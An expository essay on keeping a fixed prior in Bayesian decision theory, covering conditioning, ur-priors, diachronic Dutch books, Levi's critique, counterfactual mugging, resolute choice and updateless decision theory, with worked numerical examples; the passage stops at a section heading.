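# Keeping a fixed prior in decision theory, and why bounded agents cannot do it

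## What it means to keep a prior fixed

Bayesian decision theory describes how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions when it is uncertain about the world. The agent begins with a number for its degree of confidence in each possibility, changes those numbers as evidence comes in, and picks the action it estimates will do best on average. The core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes and now have a large following in philosophy, statistics, economics and computer science.

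An agent's prior is the set of degrees of confidence it starts with. Ordinarily, when the agent learns something, it revises these and treats the new ones as the starting point for the next piece of evidence. Some writers have proposed that the agent keep the original prior instead, as the standard for either every later belief or every later action. Both versions assume that the agent has a prior suited to this role, which a reasoner with finite time, memory and imagination may be unable to have.

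### Credence, coherence and completeness

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which philosophers write as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that her train will be late has a credence of 0.8 that it will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* relates credences to betting. If your credence in a proposition is 0.8, you may reasonably pay up to $80 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true. The link is rough, because a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a cheap bet that she fully expects to win.

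Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, the credences can't be negative and must add up to 1. The credence in any other proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A logical truth is true in all of them, so it must have credence 1, even if it is very hard to prove.

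Incoherent credences can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. By the betting rule, it will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. The two bets cost $105 together and exactly one will return $100, so the agent loses $5 whether or not the proposition is true. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together guarantee a loss.

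Completeness is a separate property. An agent's credences are complete when it has one for every proposition in the domain. Bayesians disagree about whether rationality demands this. The standard statement of the theory does, since it requires a credence in the conjunction, disjunction and negation of any propositions the agent already has credences in. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the modern theory, thought the Dutch book argument supports only a weaker requirement. He held that an agent may decline to bet on a question, and so have no credence about it, provided that the gaps could be filled without changing its existing credences. But a gap matters for decisions whenever something of value depends on the proposition without a credence, because the agent then has no number to put into its calculation.

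### Conditioning

Conditioning is the standard Bayesian way to learn. When an agent learns some evidence E and nothing more, it drops its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero. It then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor, so that they again add up to 1. As a formula:

new credence in H = old credence in (H and E) ÷ old credence in E

The agent's new credence in H is its old credence in H *given* E. The probability of every possibility compatible with E grows by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. If the agent thought one of these possibilities was twice as likely as another before learning E, it still thinks so afterwards.

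A coin will serve as the example from here on. It is either fair or double-headed, and the agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. Someone is about to toss it once. The agent's prior covers three possibilities:

- the coin is double-headed and lands heads: 0.5
- the coin is fair and lands heads: 0.25
- the coin is fair and lands tails: 0.25

The coin lands heads. The probability of a fair coin landing tails drops to zero, which leaves 0.5 for the double-headed coin and 0.25 for a fair coin landing heads. Dividing both by their sum, 0.75, makes them add up to 1 again, and the credence that the coin is double-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the coin had landed tails, that credence would have fallen to zero.

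This prior is coherent, but so are countless others, and they can support different conclusions from the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a field worker who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Depending on which coherent prior she has, conditioning on these observations may raise, lower or leave unchanged her credence that the next raven will be black. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require impartiality, roughly that credence be even across possibilities unless there is some reason to favour one. On either view, a prior determines the agent's initial credences and how it will respond to anything it might observe, so an agent that keeps its prior keeps all of those responses.

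### One prior for every later belief

Keeping a prior fixed can mean conditioning a single prior on whatever evidence you have to determine what to believe. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, traces proposals of this kind back to the 1950s. He calls the fixed function an "ur-prior". The rule is that an agent's credences at any time should equal its ur-prior conditional on all the evidence it has at that time. Writers disagree about what an ur-prior is. Some take it to be the agent's actual first credences, some the credences it should have with no evidence, and others its standards for weighing evidence.

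The coin example shows how an agent's beliefs can change while its prior stays fixed. As the tosses continue, the agent's credence that the coin is double-headed is 4/5 after two heads, 8/9 after three, and zero after any tails. These credences differ because the evidence changed, but the agent works out each one from the prior it began with, extended to cover longer runs of tosses. An agent that instead starts each day from the previous day's credences reaches the same numbers, as long as it makes no mistakes and forgets nothing.

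### One prior for the whole plan

The other serious proposal is about action and relies on expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. In the usual theory, a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility. Wolfgang Schwarz stresses in his lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* that this standard applies to the choice, not to how the agent reaches it. The agent can rely on habit or a rule of thumb if it leads to the right act.

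A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Usually, an agent observes, conditions, and then picks the best act by its new credences. It could instead compare policies *ex ante*, by their expected utility under the prior before any observation, and then take the action the best policy assigns to what it observes. Wei Dai proposed this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and the approach came to be known as updateless decision theory. A contributor writing as AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), summarized it as choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility, which is calculated from the prior.

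After the toss, a dealer offers the coin agent a $0.60 ticket that pays $1 if the coin is double-headed. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility. If the agent has seen heads and conditioned on it, its credence that the ticket will pay is 2/3. Buying then has an expected gain of about $0.667 − $0.60, or $0.067, so the agent buys. After tails, the ticket is worthless and the agent declines.

An agent that compares policies has four to consider, since there are two possible observations and two possible acts.

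| Policy | Double-headed, heads (0.5) | Fair, heads (0.25) | Fair, tails (0.25) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only if heads | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 | +$0.05 |
| Never buy | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always buy | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| Buy only if tails | $0 | $0 | −$0.60 | −$0.15 |

The best policy is to buy if the coin lands heads, so this agent buys the ticket too.

The two methods give different values for the purchase, +$0.067 and +$0.05, because they average over different cases. The updated agent averages only over the cases where the coin lands heads. The policy's value is an average over all cases, including the quarter where the coin lands tails and the agent neither gains nor loses. Heads has a prior probability of 0.75, and 0.75 × $0.067 is $0.05. The updated agent divides by 0.75 so that its credences add up to 1 again, and the agent comparing policies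 does not. Dividing every option's value by the same positive number does not change which option is best.

The same reasoning applies well beyond coins. The ex ante value of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation. Each term is the observation's prior probability multiplied by the expected utility, given that observation, of the act the policy assigns to it. If each act affects only its own term, the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately, which is what it does when it conditions first and chooses afterwards. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, accordingly notes that the two principles lead to identical policies in normal problems. They can lead to different policies when what happens after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another, for instance because somebody has predicted its behaviour.

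Dai's own example shows that an agent can learn without ever revising a probability. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent watches them being drawn out one at a time and, before each draw, states a probability that the ball will be red. A logarithmic score rewards it for putting a high probability on the colour that comes up. The agent never conditions on the draws. It chooses the function from histories of draws to predictions that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might emerge. That function is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is exactly what an agent would announce if it did condition. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls were red and the next two white, and the first five predictions were 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7 and 1/2. By the eighth draw, no red balls were left and the prediction was zero.

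### Ignoring the evidence

An agent could also keep its prior fixed in a cruder sense, by ignoring what happens. After seeing the coin land heads, such an agent still gives the two hypotheses even odds. It therefore values the ticket at $0.50, which is less than the price, and turns down a purchase that was worth making.

Nobody in this debate recommends ignoring new information, though the name "updateless" can suggest it. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a critical essay by Martín Soto, depicts an agent that is frightened of information. In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky objected that he did not recognise the updateless approach in this picture. From the updateless standpoint, learning means reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said that the picture was a caricature for illustration. An updateless agent can let its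 action depend on what it will observe, if the prior favours that, and in other situations it may decide in advance to act the same way whatever it sees.

As the table shows, an agent that ignores the toss can only always buy or never buy, and the better of these policies has an expected value of zero. Under the agent's own prior, watching the coin and acting on the result has a higher expected value than either. So a fixed prior gives the agent a reason to attend to the evidence, and the agent can see that reason before the toss.

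### Agents without a ready-made prior

The coin agent's puzzle is easy to calculate because it comes with a short list of possibilities and a number for each. But the agents that decision theorists would like to advise are bounded, meaning they have limited computation, memory and concepts. Schwarz remarks that an ideal Bayesian would still know what it had for dinner on every day of its life, while real people walk to the shop and forget to buy soap. Macé, Clifton and Kollin point out in *Open-minded updatelessness* that bounded agents may also fail to conceive of a relevant hypothesis, which is different from being unsure about it. An agent that has never thought of a weighted coin has not assigned that possibility any credence, even a low one.

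People who favour choosing by the prior know they must explain where the prior comes from. Abram Demski, who is sympathetic to the approach, counts this as a real drawback in *Coherent Care*. An agent that conditions and then acts can use whatever credences it has when it chooses, but an updateless agent also needs its prior, and Demski asks what that prior is in real life and which mathematical truths it should already contain. Soto raises a similar difficulty about an agent that meets a radically new insight it had never considered when it set its prior. The instruction to do what was best by that prior may then have no definite meaning. Conditioning on a fixed prior has the same problem, because the formula needs the agent's old credence in the evidence and its old credence in the evidence and hypothesis together, and the agent may have had neither. It is therefore unclear how either proposal,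 the one for belief or the one for action, applies to an agent without a complete and coherent prior.

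## Keeping one prior as the standard for all later beliefs

Many Bayesians hold that an agent with a complete and coherent prior should use it as the standard for every later belief. The best-known argument for this is a Dutch book argument involving bets made at different times. It relies on several assumptions, and critics have objected to both the argument and the rule itself.

### From Carnap to ur-priors

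Rudolf Carnap, who worked on inductive logic in the mid-twentieth century, at first hoped that logic alone would settle how far any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. Two people with the same evidence would then have to hold the same credences. *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (Levi 2007) describes how Carnap gradually came to accept that many probability functions might meet every requirement of logic. He began to speak of an agent's "credibility function", the rule that takes the agent from evidence to credences. Different agents could have different credibility functions, but on Levi's reading, Carnap still thought that a mature agent should keep the same one forever.

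The ur-prior rule has the same form, since it sets an agent's credences equal to its ur-prior conditional on all its evidence. One of several reasons Meacham gives for preferring this to conditioning yesterday's credences on today's evidence is that agents make mistakes. Suppose the coin agent from the previous section sees heads and should raise its credence in the double-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, but mistakenly leaves it at 1/2. The coin then lands heads again. If the agent conditions its current credences on the second toss, it reaches only 2/3, because the mistake carries over. If it conditions its ur-prior on both tosses, it reaches 4/5, the credence it would have had without the mistake. Meacham grants that ordinary conditioning can reasonably be read as a rule for ideal agents, who never make mistakes, but points out that one might still want advice for agents who do.

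An ur-prior that consists of the agent's actual first credences preserves any faults in them. The agent can correct a bad start if its ur-prior instead consists of the credences it should have had, or of good standards for weighing evidence. Meacham finds versions based on evidential standards the most promising. But an agent's standards can change, and the formula only relates its credences at a given time to the ur-prior and evidence it has then. Showing that the ur-prior must stay the same requires a further argument.

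### A Dutch book over time

David Lewis devised that argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis (*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, 2016). Philosophers call this kind of Dutch book "diachronic" because the bookie offers the bets at different times.

Consider an agent that will find out tomorrow whether E is true. Its credence in E is 0.5, and its credence in H given E is 0.6. If it conditions, it will hold 0.6 in H on learning E, but it plans to hold 0.4 instead. A bookie who knows this makes three trades:

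- **Conditional bet.** Today the agent pays $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if H is true. If E turns out false, the bookie calls off the bet and refunds the price.
- **Side ticket.** Today the agent also pays $0.10 for a ticket worth $0.20 if E is true.
- **Resale.** If E turns out true, the agent sells the bookie a $1 bet on H for $0.40. This cancels the conditional bet, so the agent has in effect sold it back at a lower price.

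| | Conditional bet | Side ticket | Resale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H both true | +$0.40 | +$0.10 | −$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| E true, H false | −$0.60 | +$0.10 | +$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| E false | $0 | −$0.10 | no trade | −$0.10 |

Each price is fair by the credences the agent has when it trades. The conditional bet is equivalent to two tickets, one paying $1 if E and H are both true and one paying $0.60 if E is false. Each ticket is worth $0.30 to the agent. The side ticket has an even chance of paying $0.20, so it is worth $0.10.

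The guaranteed loss equals the gap between the two credences in H, 0.2, multiplied by the credence in E, 0.5. If the agent planned to hold a credence in H above 0.6, the bookie would reverse each trade. If it planned to hold exactly 0.6, there would be no gap and he would make nothing.

*Against Conditionalization* (Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos, 1989) shows that Carnap himself once suggested a method that is open to this kind of exploitation. If m of the s objects observed so far have had some property, his formula gives a credence of (m + wλ) ÷ (s + λ) that the next one will have it. The term w is the share of the logical possibilities that the property covers, and λ sets how much weight this share gets relative to the observed frequency. In 1952 Carnap suggested setting λ to the square root of s.

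Suppose two of the first four objects have had a property with w = 1/4, so that λ is 2. The agent's credence that the fifth object will have the property is 2.5/6, or about 0.417. Its credence that the sixth will have it, given that the fifth does, is 3.5/7, or 0.5. But once the fifth object has been found to have the property, λ grows to the square root of 5, and the agent's credence about the sixth is about 0.492. The gap is small, but it guarantees the agent a loss of about 34 cents if it bets for stakes of $100. A bookie needs no special insight to exploit the gap, since anyone can work out from the formula what the agent will believe.

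### What the argument assumes

The Lewis–Teller argument has a number of premises:

- The agent has numerical credences, which are coherent both before and after it learns whether E is true.
- It will buy or sell any bet at the price its current credences set, and it judges each offer separately.
- It can list in advance everything it might learn, and exactly one item on the list will turn out true.
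- It has already settled what it will believe if it learns E, and the bookie knows this plan.
- It becomes certain of E only if E is true.
- It does not refuse today's bets because of the trade it expects to make tomorrow.

Bacchus and colleagues point out that to guarantee the agent a loss, the bookie must know at least whether its new credence will be above or below the conditional one. He also needs some idea of the size of the gap, because a side ticket that pays too much would leave the agent with a profit if E is true. If the agent has no deviant plan and changes its mind tomorrow in a way that nobody foresaw, the bookie cannot guarantee its loss.

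In *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, Rescorla highlights the premise that the agent learns only truths. Suppose the agent becomes certain of E when E is false. The bookie refunds the conditional bet, and the side ticket is worthless. But the agent has also sold a bet on H for $0.40. If H is also false, the agent keeps that money and ends up $0.30 ahead, so its loss is no longer guaranteed.

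Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent that foresees the whole scheme could refuse today's bets. Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* describes a reply by Brian Skyrms. Suppose the bookie improves every price for the agent by one cent. Whatever the agent does today, the bookie will also offer to buy a bet on H tomorrow if E is true. The agent foresees that it will then sell for $0.41, although by its present credences the bet will be worth $0.60. Refusing today's bets would not prevent that sale, and accepting them brings in two cents. So the agent accepts all the offers, knowing that it will lose seven cents if E is true and eight cents if E is false.

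Skyrms's reply still requires the agent to decide on the offers one at a time. An agent that could decide today on all three would see that refusing them all is better whatever happens. Rabinowicz concludes that the argument gives an agent a reason to condition only if the agent wants to decide on offers one at a time without being open to exploitation. Such agents are common because it is hard to commit to a decision about future offers. Levi was stricter and accepted Dutch book arguments only when the agent faces all the bets at once.

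A further worry is that a similar argument leads to a conclusion few people accept. Bas van Fraassen used a diachronic Dutch book to defend Reflection, the principle that your current credence in a proposition, given that your future credence in it will be some number, should be that number. Bacchus and colleagues discuss two counterexamples from W. J. Talbott. In the first, a man on his way to a party is certain that he will be unfit to drive by the end of the evening, and that he will then have zero credence that he is unfit. Reflection would require him to have zero credence now that he will be unfit to drive. In the second, someone who has spaghetti one night in ten is having it tonight, and has a credence of 0.99 that she is. A year from now she will have forgotten, and her credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. Reflection would require her credence to be 0.1 now.

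If a bookie knew that an agent would forget what she ate tonight, he could sell her a bet for $0.99 that pays $1 if she had spaghetti, then buy it back next year for $0.10. She would be sure to lose $0.89, even though her memory is no worse than most people's. She may even satisfy the ur-prior rule the whole time, if her evidence no longer includes what she has forgotten. So an agent can be open to a diachronic Dutch book without having reasoned badly.

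Rachael Briggs proposed a test meant to keep Lewis's argument for conditioning and discard van Fraassen's argument for Reflection. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test as too strict a standard for coherence and mistaken about some cases of self-doubt. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) gives a different account of what a Dutch book must show. On that account, van Fraassen's argument fails, but Lewis's remains open to dispute.

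### Levi's objection

Levi's own view starts from what he calls a confirmational commitment, the agent's rule for which credences to have on each body of evidence it might come to possess. He accepts a requirement, which he calls "confirmational conditionalization", on the commitment an agent has at any one time. If the agent's credence in H given E is 0.6 today, its commitment today must prescribe a credence of 0.6 in H for the case where E is added to its evidence.

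The usual rule of conditioning also requires the agent to move to 0.6 if it learns E tomorrow. Levi points out that this follows only if the agent still has the same commitment tomorrow. In *Degrees of Belief* (2005), he calls the demand that an agent keep its commitment fixed "confirmational tenacity" and says it is untenable.

The distinction affects whether a bookie can make a Dutch book against the agent. The Lewis–Teller agent is already inconsistent, because it plans to hold 0.4 on learning E while its present commitment prescribes 0.6. Levi's agent fully expects to hold 0.6 on learning E, but when the time comes it finds good reason to doubt its commitment and adopts another, on which its credence is 0.4. Each commitment meets the requirement while the agent has it, and the agent never had a plan to deviate that a bookie could exploit.

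Levi thinks tenacity is especially hard for subjective Bayesians to defend. They accept that two people can rationally start with different commitments, yet require each to keep theirs for life. Someone who believes in a single correct commitment can at least explain why nobody should leave it. Levi would treat commitments as he treats full beliefs. An agent needs no justification for keeping what it has, but should be ready to reconsider when a serious doubt comes up. He calls this attitude "confirmational inertia".

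A defender of the fixed prior can ask what makes a reason for revising it good. If the agent has a standard for deciding when to revise and what to adopt instead, that standard already determines what the agent should believe in every circumstance. The standard would then be the agent's real ur-prior, and it would not have changed. If the agent has no such standard, its revision looks arbitrary.

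Levi concedes part of this in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*. He sees no way to move directly from one precise commitment to another without begging the question. He proposes that the agent first retreat to a position that leaves both open, by allowing a set of probability functions instead of just one, and then look for grounds to narrow the set. He compares this to suspending judgment about a disputed belief before examining it again. He does not offer a general procedure for narrowing the set, because he thinks it depends on the agent's goals and the problem, and he describes his proposals as fragments of an account.

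The defender can fairly complain that Levi has not said in general when a revision is justified. But appealing to a hidden ur-prior has a weakness too. Bacchus and colleagues observe that one can present any change of credence as conditioning by supposing that the agent's earlier credences should have been different. If an agent can identify its "real" ur-prior only after changing its mind, the instruction to keep that ur-prior gives it no guidance beforehand.

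### Second thoughts about the evidence

Bacchus and colleagues describe a case where conditioning seems to give the wrong answer. An observer is almost sure that two evenly matched runners will tie, and he gives each the same tiny chance of winning, say 0.0017. He knows that one of them desperately needs to win, but he has always thought psychology a poor guide to results. He then learns only that somebody won. Conditioning would raise his credence in each runner's victory to 0.5. Instead, he decides that he must have underrated motivation and that the runner who needed to win probably did.

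Bacchus and colleagues insist that the observer's view before the race was reasonable when he held it. They also deny that some further piece of evidence changed his mind, since all he learned was that somebody had won. One could object that if a clear result would favour the more motivated runner, he should have given that runner a better chance from the start. Even if that is right, he could not have reached his new opinion by conditioning the credences he actually had. He has changed how he weighs evidence, which is what Levi means by revising a commitment. The case has no force against an agent whose prior already reflects everything it would conclude on further thought, but that is a stronger condition than coherence.

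Henry Kyburg, who co-wrote *Against Conditionalization*, rejected conditioning for another reason. Levi illustrates Kyburg's view with two urns. Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. Somebody draws a ball from one of them, and you have no idea which. The draw "wins" if it is a black ball from C or a white ball from D, so it has a 90% chance of winning whichever urn it comes from. You then learn that the ball is black. Kyburg would have you keep a credence of 0.9 that the draw won, which now means the same credence that the urn was C.

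Conditioning would bring you to 0.9 only if your credence in urn C had started at 0.5. If it had started at 0.1, you would now be at 0.5. Levi complains that Kyburg extracts a precise credence about the urn from complete ignorance about it. An agent with a complete prior already has a credence about the urn, so it lacks the ignorance that Kyburg's method starts from. Kyburg's position still shows that an agent can have a permanent standard of belief without conditioning on anything, because he keeps one fixed rule for getting from evidence to credences, whereas Levi recommends revising the standard.

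### Certainties that conditioning cannot undo

When an agent conditions on E, its credence in E becomes 1, and no further conditioning can lower it. Suppose the coin agent misreads the first toss and becomes certain that it landed tails. Its credence that the coin is double-headed drops to zero. Even if the coin then lands heads a hundred times in a row, that credence stays at zero, because conditioning only multiplies it by some factor. Levi objects more generally that if conditioning is the only way to change one's mind, an agent can never give up a full belief.

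Mistakes like this are hard to rule out. Rescorla argues that perception, memory and testimony can all make a person certain of something false, and that scientists routinely condition on instrument readings that could be wrong. Richard Jeffrey's alternative was to let experience shift credences without making the agent certain of anything. If the coin agent had ended with a credence of 0.99 that the toss landed tails, it would have kept a credence of about 0.007 in the double-headed coin, and ten heads in a row would have raised this to about 0.87. Rescorla sees value in Jeffrey's method but notes that researchers in statistics, economics and other fields still find it useful to model agents that become certain of what they learn.

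The ur-prior rule gives the agent another way to recover. If the agent stops counting the supposed tails as evidence, it can return to its ur-prior and condition on the ten heads alone, which gives a credence of about 0.999 that the coin is double-headed. But the rule takes the agent's evidence as given, so the agent needs some other way to recognise that a piece of evidence was bad. It can't always correct the error by conditioning on the correction, because its credence in the correction may already be zero, and the usual formula would then require dividing by zero.

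The Dutch book argument gives an agent with a complete and coherent prior a good reason to plan to condition. Any other plan for responding to E would lead it to make trades tomorrow that it regards as bad today. The agent is judging the plan by its prior, much as an updateless agent judges plans of action. The argument does not show that the agent must still accept the prior tomorrow if it has by then found an error in its evidence or a reason to weigh that evidence differently.

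## Choosing whole plans by the prior

In the coin example, conditioning first and choosing the best policy by the prior led to the same purchase, but the two methods can lead to different choices when somebody predicts the agent's behaviour. An agent may then update its credences correctly and still wish it had committed to a policy in advance. Some decision theorists think it should act as though it had, which means judging every later choice by the prior.

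### Counterfactual mugging

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses Homer's story of Ulysses, who can sail past the sirens unrestrained and decide, once he hears them, whether to go home or stay on their island, or can sail past tied to the mast. He has a reason to be tied up because he expects the song to change what he wants. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an agent that has a reason to bind itself even though its goals stay the same and it learns perfectly.

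*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version with small sums. A being called Omega can predict the agent perfectly. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules and that Omega is honest.

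| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if heads | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Refuse if heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the agent would spend up to $45 on a device that forced it to pay. If it has no such device and the coin lands heads, it conditions on that result and its credence in tails drops to zero. Paying would now cost it $10 and bring in nothing, so it refuses. The agent has made no mistake about the coin, but by its own prior, its policy of refusing is worth $45 less than a policy of paying.

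Two leading decision theories are causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they would be evidence for. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow either theory refuse Omega's request, although they would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. They therefore lack dynamic consistency, the property of never wanting to depart from the plan one earlier judged best.

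Demski and colleagues mention nuclear deterrence as a case with the same structure. A threat to retaliate prevents an attack only if the enemy believes it. After an attack, retaliation is harmful and too late to prevent it, so an agent that follows either theory would hold back. An enemy who understands this has no reason to fear the threat.

### Is it rational to pay?

With Nesov's sums of $100 and $10,000, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the coin is tossed. An agent that knew about the game in advance could secure this gain by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused to hand over the $100. Nesov designed his example to exclude such methods. His agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed on the losing side, and it will never meet Omega again, so it has to decide whether to give up $100 knowing that it will get nothing in return.

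In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000 if it had not predicted that you would refuse to pay. You would then wish you were someone who pays. Since the two outcomes were equally likely, you should want to be that kind of person, and you can only be one if you pay when asked. Another reader replied that the coin has already landed, so paying now does not increase the chance of receiving $10,000, and there is no later round in which a reputation for paying could help.

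A third reader proposed an everyday equivalent in which only two tickets remain in a prize draw. Each costs $100, and one of them will win $10,000. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Some readers said they would repay him. Others pointed out that you have a continuing relationship with Bob and want him to do you such favours again. Also, nobody had made your winnings conditional on your willingness to repay a loss. Without those differences, it is less obvious that you should repay Bob.

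Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether an agent that knows the coin landed heads should still give weight to what would have happened after tails. Demski and colleagues compare updateless choice to being utilitarian towards one's possible selves, accepting that one loses $10 so that another can gain $100. A critic can answer that a utilitarian transfers money between people who exist, whereas the self who saw tails doesn't exist. An agent that cares only about what actually happens has an intelligible reason to refuse to pay the $10, but it can't defend refusal as the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

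### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) deals with a similar conflict between plans and later choices, but without a predictor. McClennen was interested in people whose attitudes to risk do not fit expected utility theory. Maurice Allais's puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the problem.

Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and another pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. Both pay nothing on the rest. Many people prefer the $2,500 option, since a 33% chance feels much like a 34% chance and the prize is bigger. Now suppose they will learn before choosing whether the ticket is one of the first 34. If it is, the $2,400 is certain, while the other option still carries a small risk of paying nothing. A person who values certainty highly may plan to take the $2,500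 option but prefer the $2,400 after learning that the ticket is one of the first 34.

A "myopic" chooser, in McClennen's terms, makes each decision as it comes and abandons the plan. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees this and considers only plans she expects to carry out. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan she prefers and keeps to it.

Sophistication can cost an agent money. The person in the example might pay a friend $10 to hold her ticket and take the gamble for her. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up $10 worse off than if she had stuck to the gamble herself. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of McClennen's book, describes a sophisticated agent who hires an entrepreneur in this way for a modest fee, although he could do better in every case by carrying out the plan himself.

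The same chapter takes up the objection that resolutions don't work. On this view, an agent who tries to be resolute will still choose as if the decision were new when the time comes, and so will end up behaving like a myopic chooser. If so, the resolute plan was never available, and the sophisticated agent lost nothing by ignoring it. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* traces this doubt to Robert Strotz, who suggested in 1956 that an agent would need some device to bind itself. McClennen and Mark Machina argued that it could manage without one.

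Being resolute also means giving up what economists call consequentialism, here the view that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The resolute person in the example takes the gamble partly because of a plan she made when the draw could still have gone against her, so the value of her choice depends on events that did not occur. The same paper observes that this dependence is obvious in game theory but controversial for decisions by a single agent.

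A resolute agent that had adopted the paying policy before the toss would hand over the $10. But Nesov's agent did not know about the game before the toss, so it never had the chance to adopt a policy. Paying is justified only if an agent should carry out the plan it *would* have made. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents updateless choice as a kind of cooperation with one's past self. In the mugging, the past self never asked for this cooperation, although it would have wanted it.

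### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai reached his theory by asking what algorithm an agent should run. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he wrote the mugging as a short computer program. If the coin lands heads, the program runs the agent's algorithm to see whether the agent pays. If it lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what the same algorithm would do after heads. The algorithm's output for heads therefore affects both cases, as long as the prediction is good enough.

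The prediction need not be perfect. Suppose Omega is equally reliable about agents that pay and agents that refuse, and predicts correctly with probability q. Paying is then worth 50q − 5 dollars ex ante, and refusing is worth 50(1 − q). Paying is worth more whenever q is above 0.55.

The feasibility objection is easier to answer for an agent built this way. The agent makes its later judgments by the prior too, so it does not have to resist a later judgment that paying is a waste. A person who tries to follow the theory may still feel that she is throwing the money away, and McClennen's critics would doubt that she can go through with paying.

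Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, picks one action at a time:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a)

Here o is the agent's observation, u is utility, and π* is the agent's own policy, so π*(o) is its response to o. E is the expectation under the prior, conditional on "I respond to o with a" but not on o having happened. In the mugging, the agent that sees heads therefore compares the average results of paying and refusing after heads, over both heads and tails. Paying averages $45 and refusing averages zero, so it pays.

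This version can fail when good results require the agent to coordinate its responses to several observations. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a red button and a green one. The agent presses one of them, and the experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second try, and asks it to press again. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. It knows these payments throughout.

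Two green presses are best. But suppose the agent's prior gives probability r to its other press being red, whatever it does on this one. Pressing red then has an expected value of 5r dollars, and pressing green has an expected value of 10(1 − r), so red has the higher expected value whenever r is greater than 2/3. If the prior assigns such an r for both presses, the agent presses red twice and collects $5. Its pessimism about itself is then accurate, and the formula gives it no reason to reconsider.

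The fault arises because the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked the same, a single response would cover both, and an agent using UDT 1.0 would compare $10 for green with $5 for red.

In 2010 Dai published a correction, UDT 1.1, which chooses all the responses together:

π* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π)

The agent now compares four policies. Pressing green twice is worth $10, pressing red twice is worth $5, and each mixed policy is worth nothing. The agent's guess about its other press no longer matters, because each policy specifies both presses. This requires a larger calculation, since the agent must consider combinations of responses and not just the actions available now.

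### Evidence that still counts

Demski and colleagues show that how Omega makes its prediction determines whether an updateless agent in the mugging pays regardless of what it learns about the coin. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent's prior treats every bias as equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some trial tosses before the toss that counts.

In one variant, Omega asks only what the agent would do after seeing the actual trial tosses. The agent should then pay if its updated probability of heads is below 10/11, where the expected loss from paying $10 equals the expected gain from the $100 prize. After ten heads in ten trials, the updated probability of heads is 11/12, which is above 10/11, so the agent refuses. UDT 1.1 gives the same answer as conditioning on the trial tosses, because paying after those ten heads has no effect on cases where the trials went differently.

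In another variant, Omega considers every series of trial tosses the agent might have seen. If the final toss lands tails, Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of being someone who pays. Planning to pay after ten heads therefore raises the expected reward whenever the final toss lands tails. Planning to pay after any given series gains $50 times the probability of that series and costs at most $10 times that probability, so the agent should pay even after ten heads.

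Updateless choice can also differ from conditioning when the agent's response changes how probable the various observations are.

### Whether the agent would modify itself

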